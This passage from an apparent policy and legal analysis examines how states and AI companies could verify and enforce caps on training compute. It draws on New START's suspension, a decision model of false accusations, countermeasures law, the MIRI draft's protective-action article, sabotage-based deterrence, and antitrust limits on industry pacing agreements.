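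Russia's terms for returning also suggest that the conversions were not the main reason. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov as saying that the suspension would last at least until the United States gave up its hostile policy, above all over Ukraine. An offer to let Russia check the converted bombers would not have met that condition. In *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), the Polish Institute of International Affairs called the suspension groundless and an attempt to force concessions over Ukraine. The evidence supports that view better than it supports Russia's legal case, though no court ever ruled on whether the suspension was legal.

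The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in kind. It withheld its own data in March 2023. In June it stopped most notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

The main limits largely held. FAS's *The Aftermath* quotes later American reports that Russia carried out no "large-scale activity above the Treaty limits", though one report said Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of 2024. American intelligence reached these conclusions without inspections.

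A compute cap would be harder to maintain under such a partial suspension. Satellite images can reveal missile silos and bombers, but not whether a data centre is training a model or serving users. If one party still respected the cap but expelled the inspectors, the other would soon have little basis for believing that it was complying.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, and Trump had called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). On the day it expired, Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said it was "being grossly violated" (post reproduced in The War Zone, 2026). He wanted a new treaty instead. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

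Six months later the two governments were holding no talks on a replacement, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) reports that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed at Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They do not appear to have agreed any new limits. Russia's suspension did not end New START, but the treaty had no inspections or regular data exchanges in its last three years, and it left no working verification system for a successor to use.

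### A model of the accuser's choice

In both cases the accuser had something to gain from suspension besides protection against cheating. A simple model shows how such a gain changes how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

Suppose a state thinks that its rival is cheating with probability p. If it stays in the treaty while the rival cheats, it loses L. If it suspends the treaty against an honest rival, it loses C, because it has destroyed a useful agreement and damaged its reputation. Whether or not the rival is cheating, suspension also brings a gain g from being free to race. The expected losses are:

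loss from staying = pL

loss from suspending = (1 − p)C − g

The state does better by suspending when the second loss is smaller than the first, which happens when:

p > (C − g) / (C + L)

Let L and C both be 10. A state with nothing to gain from racing (g = 0) should suspend only if it thinks the probability of cheating is above 50 per cent. If it would gain 6 from racing, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. The table applies this to the probabilities from the earlier example of alarms and inspections.

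| Evidence | Chance of cheating | Loss from staying | Loss from suspending, g = 0 | Loss from suspending, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, then an inspection that finds nothing | 9% | 0.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 |
| One alarm | 32% | 3.2 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Two independent alarms | 81% | 8.1 | 1.9 | −4.1 |

After one alarm, only the state that wants to race suspends. It need not lie about the evidence, since both states believe that cheating is 32 per cent likely. If the treaty lets a party suspend when it "considers" the risk unacceptable, the state that wants to race can sincerely say that it does. Neither state suspends after a clean inspection, and both suspend after a second independent alarm. Better evidence therefore reduces the effect of the conflict of interest, unless the gain, g, is very large. If g is 10 or more, the threshold for suspending is zero or lower, and the state that wants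 to race gains by suspending even without evidence.

Other governments cannot infer a selfish motive from an early suspension. A state with no interest in racing would also have a threshold of 20 per cent if it expected to lose 40 from a rival's cheating instead of 10. A government that sincerely thinks a secret training run could end its independence will act on the same weak evidence as one that wants an excuse.

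A treaty could offset the gain by penalising a state whose accusation proved false, but the penalty would have to be larger than the gain. In the example, a gain of 6 requires a penalty of 12 to bring the threshold back to 50 per cent, because a state at that threshold always receives the gain but expects to incur the penalty only half the time. The penalty would also deter honest states from acting on a correct suspicion, and somebody would have to rule that the accusation was false.

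Negotiators could instead leave an accuser little to gain from a false alarm. The accuser would be allowed to protect itself by immediately halting chip shipments to the suspect or no longer sharing sensitive information with it, but would have to stay within the cap until inspectors had reported. A state that was sure of its rival's guilt would find this frustrating, especially if the inspection took weeks.

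The model assumes that suspension removes all the harm of a rival's cheating, although the rival would still have its illegal AI model. It treats the estimate of p as independent of g, but officials who want to race may also find weak evidence more convincing. It includes no third country and no option between staying in the agreement and suspending it. It also leaves out the rival's reaction. A rival that expects an accusation may suspend first, and if both states then race towards a system that neither can control, C could be far larger than either government assumed.

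### Breakdown without cheating

The model also covers only a single decision, while the parties to a cap would face the same choice month after month. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), by the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter, studies a repeated problem of this kind among firms in a cartel, which limit their output to keep prices high.

No firm in their model can see what the others produce. Each sees only the market price, which may fall because one of them has secretly sold more or because demand happened to be weak. So if the price drops below a set level, all the firms increase production for a fixed period, which wipes out most of their profits, and then return to limiting output.

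When the firms set the rule correctly, none of them cheats, because the risk of setting off a price war outweighs the profit from cheating. Price wars still break out, because weak demand sometimes lowers prices too. Every firm can work out that nobody cheated, but still carries out the punishment, because if the firms overlooked low prices, each could secretly sell more and blame the market.

A compute cap with imperfect monitoring could fail in the same way. Suppose two states both comply, but each month the monitors have a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about each state, and any alarm leads to suspension. The chance of at least one suspension is then about 21 per cent in the first year and 70 per cent within five years.

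If the states instead waited for two independent alarms about the same party in the same month, the five-year figure would fall to about 1 per cent. Deterrence would be somewhat weaker, because monitors that each detect 90 per cent of violations would both raise an alarm for only 81 per cent of them. The lower figure seems worth the weaker deterrence, provided that the alarms really are independent.

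Green and Porter's cartel also has two advantages that states would lack. All the firms see the same price, so they agree on when a price war should begin, while two governments with separate intelligence agencies may disagree about whether there has been an alarm. The price war ends on a date that everyone knows in advance, whereas under the Russian law that formalised the suspension of New START, only the president could decide to return to the treaty. Negotiators could make any suspension of a compute cap expire after a fixed period, but unlike a price war, the suspension could leave one side with a powerful new model when the cap resumed.

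## Acting against a suspected violator before any ruling

Suspending a compute cap does not stop the rival's training run. A government that wants to stop the run has to put pressure on the other state or interfere with its chips. International law forbids nearly all use of force. It allows some pressure before any court has ruled, but the accuser usually bears the risk of being wrong.

### Unfriendly acts and countermeasures

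The safest responses break no promise. If no treaty obliges the first state in the opening case to sell AI chips to the second, it can stop selling them immediately and will owe nothing if its suspicion proves false. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion.

A countermeasure does break a promise, for example by withholding chips that a treaty requires one state to supply. Unlike suspension under Article 60, it leaves the obligation in force and gives the state a temporary excuse for not performing it. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets these conditions:

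- The other state must actually have broken an obligation owed to the state that responds.
- The response must aim to make that state comply, not to punish it, and may withhold only what the responding state owes to it.
- The responding state must first demand compliance, give notice of its plans and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer for urgent steps that preserve its rights, such as a temporary freeze of assets.
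- The response must be in proportion to the injury, taking account of how serious the breach was and which rights are at stake.
- As far as possible, the state must choose steps that let it resume performance later.
- It may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights or ignore a dispute procedure that binds both states.
- It must stop once the breach has ended and a tribunal with power to bind both states has the case, unless the other state obstructs the tribunal.

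The International Law Commission wrote that a state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril". If the second state was only using its chips to answer users, the first state breached the treaty by withholding the promised chips, even if it made an honest mistake.

In 1978 an arbitral tribunal ruled on a dispute in which France had refused to let an American airline switch aircraft in London, and the United States had responded by ordering Air France to stop flying to Los Angeles. The tribunal seemed to take a softer view when it remarked that each state establishes its legal situation for itself. But it found that France had broken their aviation agreement. As the commission pointed out, the tribunal never decided that an unjustified belief in a breach would have made the American response lawful.

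The accuser may also find later that no tribunal can confirm the breach. *Countermeasures*, which prints the commission's final commentary with later rulings, describes a 2008 case that an American company, Corn Products, brought against Mexico over a tax. Mexico defended the tax as a countermeasure against alleged US violations of a trade agreement. The arbitrators had no jurisdiction over the United States, so they could not determine whether it had violated the agreement, and Mexico's defence failed. They also held that a countermeasure against a state cannot remove rights that a treaty gives directly to that state's companies. A government that seized a foreign developer's chips could face a similar claim.

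Exceeding the cap would be a particularly poor countermeasure. A countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the wrongdoer, so the accuser would still be violating its obligation to every other party. It would also be hard to reverse, because deleting the new model would not erase what its developers had learned. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was not a lawful countermeasure because it was disproportionate, depriving Hungary of its fair share of the river.

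Withholding promised chips or access to cloud computing would be easier to defend. The accuser could also respond in another field, such as trade, but a response closely related to the breach is more likely to be proportionate.

### How fast a training run can finish

A suspected violator with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second if it used 40 per cent of that capacity. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. The table compares this time with several deadlines, assuming that training starts when each period begins.

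| Event | Time | Computing done | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host must admit inspectors after the Council's call (MIRI draft) | 24 hours | 3.5 × 10^23 | 35% |
| Accused must acknowledge the complaint (MIRI draft) | 36 hours | 5.2 × 10^23 | 52% |
| The run reaches the cap | 2.9 days | 10^24 | 100% |
| Accused must explain itself (MIRI draft) | 5 days | 1.7 × 10^24 | 173% |
| Ordinary notice before ending a treaty (Vienna Convention) | 3 months | 3.1 × 10^25 | about 3,100% |

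A run that began on the day of the complaint could therefore finish two days before the accused had to explain it, so a ruling that waited for the explanation would come too late to stop the run.

But the draft's cap is well below the computing used for the largest models, so the example does not show that waiting would be disastrous. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same 10,000 chips about nine and a half months, which leaves time for an explanation and an inspection. A million chips could do it in 2.9 days, but they would be very hard to hide.

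This margin would shrink as algorithms improve. At the pace cited earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP four years from now would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. If the accuser discovers a run only after it has finished, even acting within hours cannot prevent it.

Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that their agreement leaves too little time to stop a state that decides to break out of it. If the coalition dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. But their agreement keeps the chips so that people can go on using current AI models. It relies instead on verification and on governments' willingness to enforce it, if necessary under Article XII.

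### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

Article XII lets a member take "Protective Actions" when there is "credible evidence" that a state or private group is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the draft's main rules. The target does not have to be a member. MIRI describes an escalation from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling hardware. The article expressly allows military attacks on AI hardware.

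The article does not name anyone to assess the evidence first. It is not self-judging, but the draft gives no tribunal jurisdiction, so in practice the state that wants to act would judge the evidence itself. Because the draft assumes that any unauthorised run over the limits is aimed at superintelligence, even a run 2 per cent over the cap could meet the test. The only remaining barrier to an attack would then be the requirement that actions be necessary and proportionate.

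Four other safeguards are also weaker than they look:

- Protective actions are a last resort, after steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. However, the duty to try those steps first does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and an accuser could describe almost any training run as time-sensitive.
- The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It need not publish its evidence, and it may delay the statement for security reasons.
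- Members promise not to retaliate against "measured" actions that meet the article's requirements. A government whose innocent data centre had just been destroyed would deny that the attack met them. Non-members have promised nothing.
- The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. The United States and China could each try to block a finding against themselves, and the article provides no compensation for a mistake.

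A review held after a party has already acted might achieve little. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, saying that a soil sample linked the factory to nerve gas. Outside experts disputed the evidence, and the Security Council never sent the investigators Sudan had asked for.

Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that states might attack a superintelligence project anyway, and that an explicit text deters violators and limits abuse. The limits, which include a ban on using an attack to annex territory or change a regime, have some value. But the draft could keep them and still require the technical body to confirm the facts before anyone used force.

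### Self-defence under the UN Charter

Article XII bases its powers on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack.

Some governments, including those of the United States and Britain, also claim a right to act against an imminent attack. They often cite Daniel Webster, then the American secretary of state, who wrote in 1841 that the need to act must leave "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The International Court of Justice has not settled whether this right exists.

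The best argument for the draft is that nobody may be able to stop a superintelligence once it exists, so the training run could be the last chance to act. This might be persuasive if the rival planned to use the model as a weapon. But the draft's main concern is that developers will lose control of the model, and self-defence is hard to apply to an accident that may not happen.

The draft cites several operations as precedents, including the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that states carry out such attacks, but they don't establish that the attacks are lawful. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, although Israel claimed self-defence.

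Members could argue that they had consented to such force by joining the agreement. The African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide, but only after its assembly of governments decides to. Under Article XII, a single rival could decide to use force, and the accused would surely withdraw its consent before the attack. Non-members would not have consented in the first place.

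Article XII could make the whole agreement void, because most lawyers regard the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, the parties could not save the agreement by removing that article. A tribunal would more likely read Article XII as permitting only the force that the UN Charter already allows. The agreement would then survive, but Article XII would not give any state a new right to bomb a data centre.

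### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Unlike Article XII, the basic form of MAIM needs no treaty, so a state could act without alleging a breach.

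*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state that alone had superintelligence could dominate the others, which could not trust its promises. Large data centres are hard to hide and vulnerable to attack, so rivals would be tempted to disable them. The paper therefore recommends that states tell one another in advance what would provoke sabotage and how the sabotage would escalate. Its main example of a trigger is AI research that runs without human researchers, because this might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

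Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, that the threat is not credible. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances in different fields, which would leave no obvious moment to attack. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs that are easy to misread.

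According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the proposal also requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival states to observe and sabotage them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal acknowledges. If better security ruled out covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

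Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden advances would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They argue that clear warnings and gradual escalation would reduce the danger, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections. They are right that the temptation to attack would exist anyway, but a policy of striking before a project succeeds gives the accuser less time to check its evidence.

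Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use, so a state may not threaten a missile strike that it could not lawfully carry out. A cyber operation that only paused a training run might not count as force and might qualify as a countermeasure, if the target state had in fact broken an obligation. Destroying that state's chips would be much harder to justify, because the International Law Commission's commentary treats irreparable damage as a possible sign that an act is punishment rather than a countermeasure.

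Mazarr proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and that each make its own more resilient. The promise would fit well with a compute cap, but his suggestions for resilience include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make it harder for inspectors to find the chips.

### Chips that need several parties' approval

States could also use chips designed to let them stop a training run. Finke mentions proposals in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt a rival's development by withholding its key. In a simple version, each chip would work only with a digital licence that expires unless all the key-holders sign a renewal. To stop the 10,000 chips in the example before they reached the cap, the licence would have to last less than 2.9 days.

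Withholding the keys that a suspected violator's chips need to run would be faster than waiting for any council to rule, and it would kill nobody. If two rivals withheld keys from each other, both would stop, whereas both might race if they suspended the cap. But a government could also claim to suspect a violation in order to damage a competitor's industry. Because the same chips might be serving hospitals and banks, even the threat of a shutdown would give that government great power.

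Requiring approval from only a majority of key-holders would reduce each one's power to shut down the chips. Suppose five key-holders each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly withholding approval in any month, independently of the others. If the chips need all five approvals, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year is about 45 per cent. If they need only three, it falls to about 0.01 per cent. However, allies would not act independently, and a real violator with two friends among the key-holders could keep its chips running.

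Negotiators could limit the damage by having the keys control only the fast connections between groups of chips that large training runs need. Users would keep their services while inspectors investigated. The treaty could also restore the connections after a fixed time unless a panel confirmed the suspicion. None of this would work if the chips lacked the necessary hardware or the accused state learned to bypass the lock.

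### A mutual freeze pending inspection

A treaty could achieve much of the same effect without special chips. If one state made a credible accusation, the accused state would switch off the suspected cluster and the accuser would switch off one of its own of equal size. Both would stay off until inspectors had reported. The table compares this with other steps.

| Step | What the accuser needs | If the accusation is false |
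|---|---|---|
| Stop voluntary chip sales | No proof of a breach | Sales can resume |
| Mutual freeze | A treaty clause and credible evidence | Both sides lose some computing time |
| Withhold chips promised by treaty | An actual breach, a demand and notice | The accuser has broken the treaty |
| Destroy chips by sabotage | Probably no lawful basis | The accuser owes compensation, and the rival may retaliate |
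| Bomb the data centre | Self-defence or Security Council authority | People may have died, and war may follow |

The freeze is cheap compared with the last two. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the three thousand chips in the opening case would cost about $94 million. If the chips last five years, ten idle days would cost each side about $500,000 of that, plus any income lost from users.

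The accuser has less reason to invent a suspicion because it also loses computing time. A state with many spare chips would hardly notice the loss, so the treaty might instead require each side to switch off the same share of its total capacity. The treaty would also have to limit repeated accusations. Under the draft's ceiling of 20 challenge inspections a year, ten-day freezes could disrupt a rival for 200 days a year.

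The interim nuclear deal with Iran shows that rivals can accept a temporary freeze before settling their dispute. From January 2014, Iran limited its uranium enrichment while other governments suspended some sanctions, and international inspectors monitored the limits during the negotiations that followed. The freeze itself took months to negotiate, so an AI treaty would need to set the terms of any freeze before an accusation is made.

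A freeze cannot stop a cluster nobody has found. But if the treaty required the freeze, refusing to switch off a known cluster would itself be a breach, and much easier to prove than secret training. The accuser could then take countermeasures against the refusal even if it was wrong about what the chips had computed.

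## Agreements among AI developers

A developer that suspects a rival company of cheating has only the rights that a contract or the general law gives it. It cannot impose sanctions or take countermeasures. The leading American developers do not appear to have signed any contract that limits the pace of their work. Since September 2026, they have made public promises instead.

### What the companies promised

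On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Independent organisations such as METR would get the same kind of access to a company's systems as its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Coordination among companies in democratic countries. They would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Holland & Knight list three things that they might limit: training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.
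3. Coordination with other governments, including China's, backed by inspections.

Anthropic adopted only the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that "the direction is correct". Neither named anything his company would do or stop doing.

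Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been discussing safety for several weeks and were working on an industry standards body. But no signed agreement on pace seems to have followed by early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the essay. Signatories of the White House Accord agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). That accord deals with each company's internal controls.

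On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait until January to start pre-training its next flagship model, at least six weeks later than planned. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research runs would continue and that he might extend the delay if the company's safeguards were not ready. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability. These were separate statements, so neither Anthropic nor a rival would break a promise to the other by training a large model in December.

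### How a pacing contract would treat an accusation

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A contract could ease that pressure by binding several companies at once, but it would need a limit that outsiders can measure.

Training compute is one candidate measure. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI has suggested another, the perplexity its models reach in pre-training. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. It measures ability more directly than compute does, but it depends on the test text and how the model divides that text into pieces. Two companies could report different figures for equally good models unless the contract specified both.

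Suppose that developers X, Y and Z promise one another not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP before the end of the year. X then learns that Y has kept 100,000 H100s busy for 29 days, long enough to reach the limit at the rate calculated earlier. Y replies that it was using the chips to serve users.

In the United States, state law governs most contracts, and courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law. Under its rules, a developer may suspend its own performance if the other developer commits a material breach, and may terminate the contract if the other does not cure the breach in time. To decide whether a breach is material, judges consider how much of the expected benefit the injured party lost, whether money could compensate for that loss, how much the breaching party would forfeit, how likely it is to cure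 the breach, and whether it acted in good faith.

This test gives more weight to the size of a breach than Article 60 of the Vienna Convention does. A run 2 per cent over the limit could be a material breach of a treaty, but in a contract case a court would probably call it minor if it was an honest mistake. X could then claim damages but would still have to keep to the limit.

American law also gives a party an option short of alleging a breach. If it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the other party will perform, it may demand adequate assurance and, if reasonable, suspend its own performance until it receives that assurance. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, a party that fails to give assurance within a reasonable time of at most 30 days has repudiated the contract. New York's highest court extended the rule to a long-term electricity contract in 1998 but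 declined to extend it to every contract. Companies that want to rely on the rule should therefore write it into their agreement.

They should also shorten it, because 100,000 H100s could reach the limit again in 30 days. Y could give good assurance within a day or two by letting its embedded evaluators read the job records and report the result to X. The contract would have to permit that report, since evaluators normally owe the company confidentiality.

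In the meantime, X may suspend its own obligations only to the extent that is reasonable. It could probably stop sending Y its safety research. Starting its own prohibited training run would be much harder to defend, because X could not undo the run if Y's answer proved satisfactory.

Commercial contracts often require written notice of a breach and a period, commonly 30 days, for the other side to cure it. A late payment is easy to cure, but it is unclear what would cure a prohibited training run that has already finished, so X, Y and Z could define the cure in advance. For example, Y might have to seal the model with the evaluators and stop all large training runs for as long as the prohibited run had lasted. Without such a definition, X would argue that it could terminate immediately because the breach was incurable, and Y would argue that X had denied it the chance to cure.

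The table shows X's position at each step, assuming that the contract includes a right to demand assurance.

| What X does | What it needs | If Y was only serving users |
|---|---|---|
| Demands assurance | Reasonable grounds for doubt | X has done nothing wrong |
| Suspends some performance while it waits | Reasonable grounds and a reasonable choice of what to suspend | X has done nothing wrong |
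| Stops performing because of a breach | An actual material breach | X is in breach |
| Terminates the contract | A material breach that Y failed to cure in time | X has repudiated the contract |

### Stopping on a mistaken accusation

The Michigan Supreme Court decided a small case of this kind, *Walker & Co. v. Harrison*, in 1957. A couple who ran a dry-cleaning business had rented a neon sign that the rental company was supposed to maintain. Someone hit the sign with a tomato, rust appeared, and the company was slow to clean it. The couple sent a telegram saying the company had "continually voided" the contract, and they stopped paying.

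The court held that the delay in cleaning was irritating but not a material breach. The couple had committed the material breach themselves by refusing to pay, and the company won. The judges warned that it is "fraught with peril" for one side to decide for itself that the other has committed a material breach.

X would take the same risk. If it honestly but wrongly believed that Y had cheated, X would still be liable unless the contract made the clause self-judging. Y could then stop performing and claim damages. Z would also have a claim if X's promise to Z did not depend on Y's conduct. American contract law has no rule as specific as Article 60 for agreements with three or more parties, so a court would have to work this out from the contract's wording.

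The threat of damages might not restrain X much. Y would struggle to prove, with the certainty courts require, how much money it lost because X trained a better model. The parties could fix a sum in advance, but courts refuse to enforce one far above any reasonable forecast of the loss. A company that expected to gain billions from being first might accept the risk of paying. It would also need less evidence before it acted, as explained in the earlier model of the accuser's choice.

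An injunction would be more useful than money. A court can issue a temporary order within days, and some arbitration rules provide an emergency arbitrator just as quickly. X could seek an order requiring Y to switch off the suspicious cluster while the evaluators investigate, and X would stay within the limit in the meantime. This is faster than anything available between states, and American companies usually obey their own courts. But a judge would grant the order only if the contract was lawful, and a pacing contract may be unlawful.

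### When antitrust law would make the contract void

A breach does not void a treaty or a contract, but an illegal purpose can void a contract. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts will not enforce a promise that violates it.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight, some agreements, such as price fixing and simple restrictions on output, are illegal per se under the act, meaning that judges do not ask whether they did any good. Judges assess most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The firm thinks that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, and that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court finds illegal per se.

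Past cases support that warning. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors claim that competition itself is unreasonable. In 1990 it held that a group of lawyers had broken the law by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until their fees rose, even though higher fees might have improved the defendants' representation.

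The antitrust risk depends on the form of the agreement. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down together, which is much riskier, with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A rule requiring models that can break into computers on their own to pass certain tests before release would fall between the two. It resembles a product-safety standard, and courts have often judged such standards under the rule of reason. A cap on every developer's training compute looks more like an agreement to produce less.

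On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

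The plaintiffs may have difficulty proving that an agreement existed. Executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily promised one another anything, and none of them named a limit. A signed contract would remove that difficulty, and the more precisely it defined a breach, the more easily a plaintiff could prove what the companies had agreed to restrict.

If X sued to enforce the limit, Y could admit the training run and still win by showing that the limit was an unlawful restraint of trade. Any party that wanted to leave the deal could make the same argument without alleging a breach. The argument would be risky, though, because the company would be admitting that it took part in an illegal agreement. Customers could then sue it for triple damages, and the Justice Department can prosecute the most clear-cut restraints as crimes.

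A court might still enforce some promises in the same document. In 1959 the Supreme Court made a buyer pay for onions he had received, even though he claimed that the sale was part of an illegal plan to keep other onions off the market. By analogy, a court might make the companies pay the evaluators they had hired even if it refused to enforce the training limit, which was the part X wanted most.

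### Whether the companies need an exemption

Amodei expected this problem. He wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, also thought the three companies could work together on safety without a waiver.

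The two positions concern different activities, so they conflict less than they seem to. A company can admit evaluators without coordinating with anyone else, and competitors can usually discuss how to test for dangerous behaviour. Altman's view is reasonable for that work, but it would be a poor guide for companies that wanted to agree on how fast to train. The plaintiffs in *Buist* use the exchange against both men, arguing that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the risk and that going ahead without one shows intent.

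Holland & Knight describe statutory antitrust safe harbours, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, as only partial. That act guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and, if the ventures notify the government, limits private plaintiffs to their actual losses. But its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a pacing contract would.

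Sharing information is also risky. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, asks the two agencies to restore a safe harbour they once gave hospitals and other health-care providers. Restoring it would help pacing very little. The old rule covered statistics that were at least three months old and drawn from at least five providers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of the data. The four companies in the lawsuit could not meet that test by themselves, and the rule would not cover what X needs to know, which is what Y is training this week.

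The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Its answer does not bind private plaintiffs, and the department looks unlikely to give a favorable one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, and that the administration called the request "moat-digging".

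Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to an exemption for a similar reason. He told readers of Amodei's essay that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". This is a serious objection to a waiver that lets the companies choose the limit, but a weaker one if the waiver only lets them carry out a limit set by a public body.

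A statute would avoid the problem. If Congress set the pace, each company would be obeying the law and would not need its rivals' consent. X also could not release itself from its obligations by accusing Y of a breach, and could only report Y to the regulator. Companies may lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint petitions to government. By 30 November Amodei was asking for legislation, including a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks replied that large laboratories could absorb the cost of his proposals but start-ups could not.

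### Promises that each company can revise

The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to slow down does not violate it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a unilateral safety policy that refers to what competitors do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". The first two rows of the table below apply only to "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that have dramatically sped up AI progress by helping with research.

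| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Where the promise stops |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary | "as far as we can tell" |
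| It has "strong evidence" that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it | No duty to delay |

Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. The company acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its "best judgment". A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. Outside reviewers may publicly dispute the company's risk reports, but they cannot overrule its decisions.

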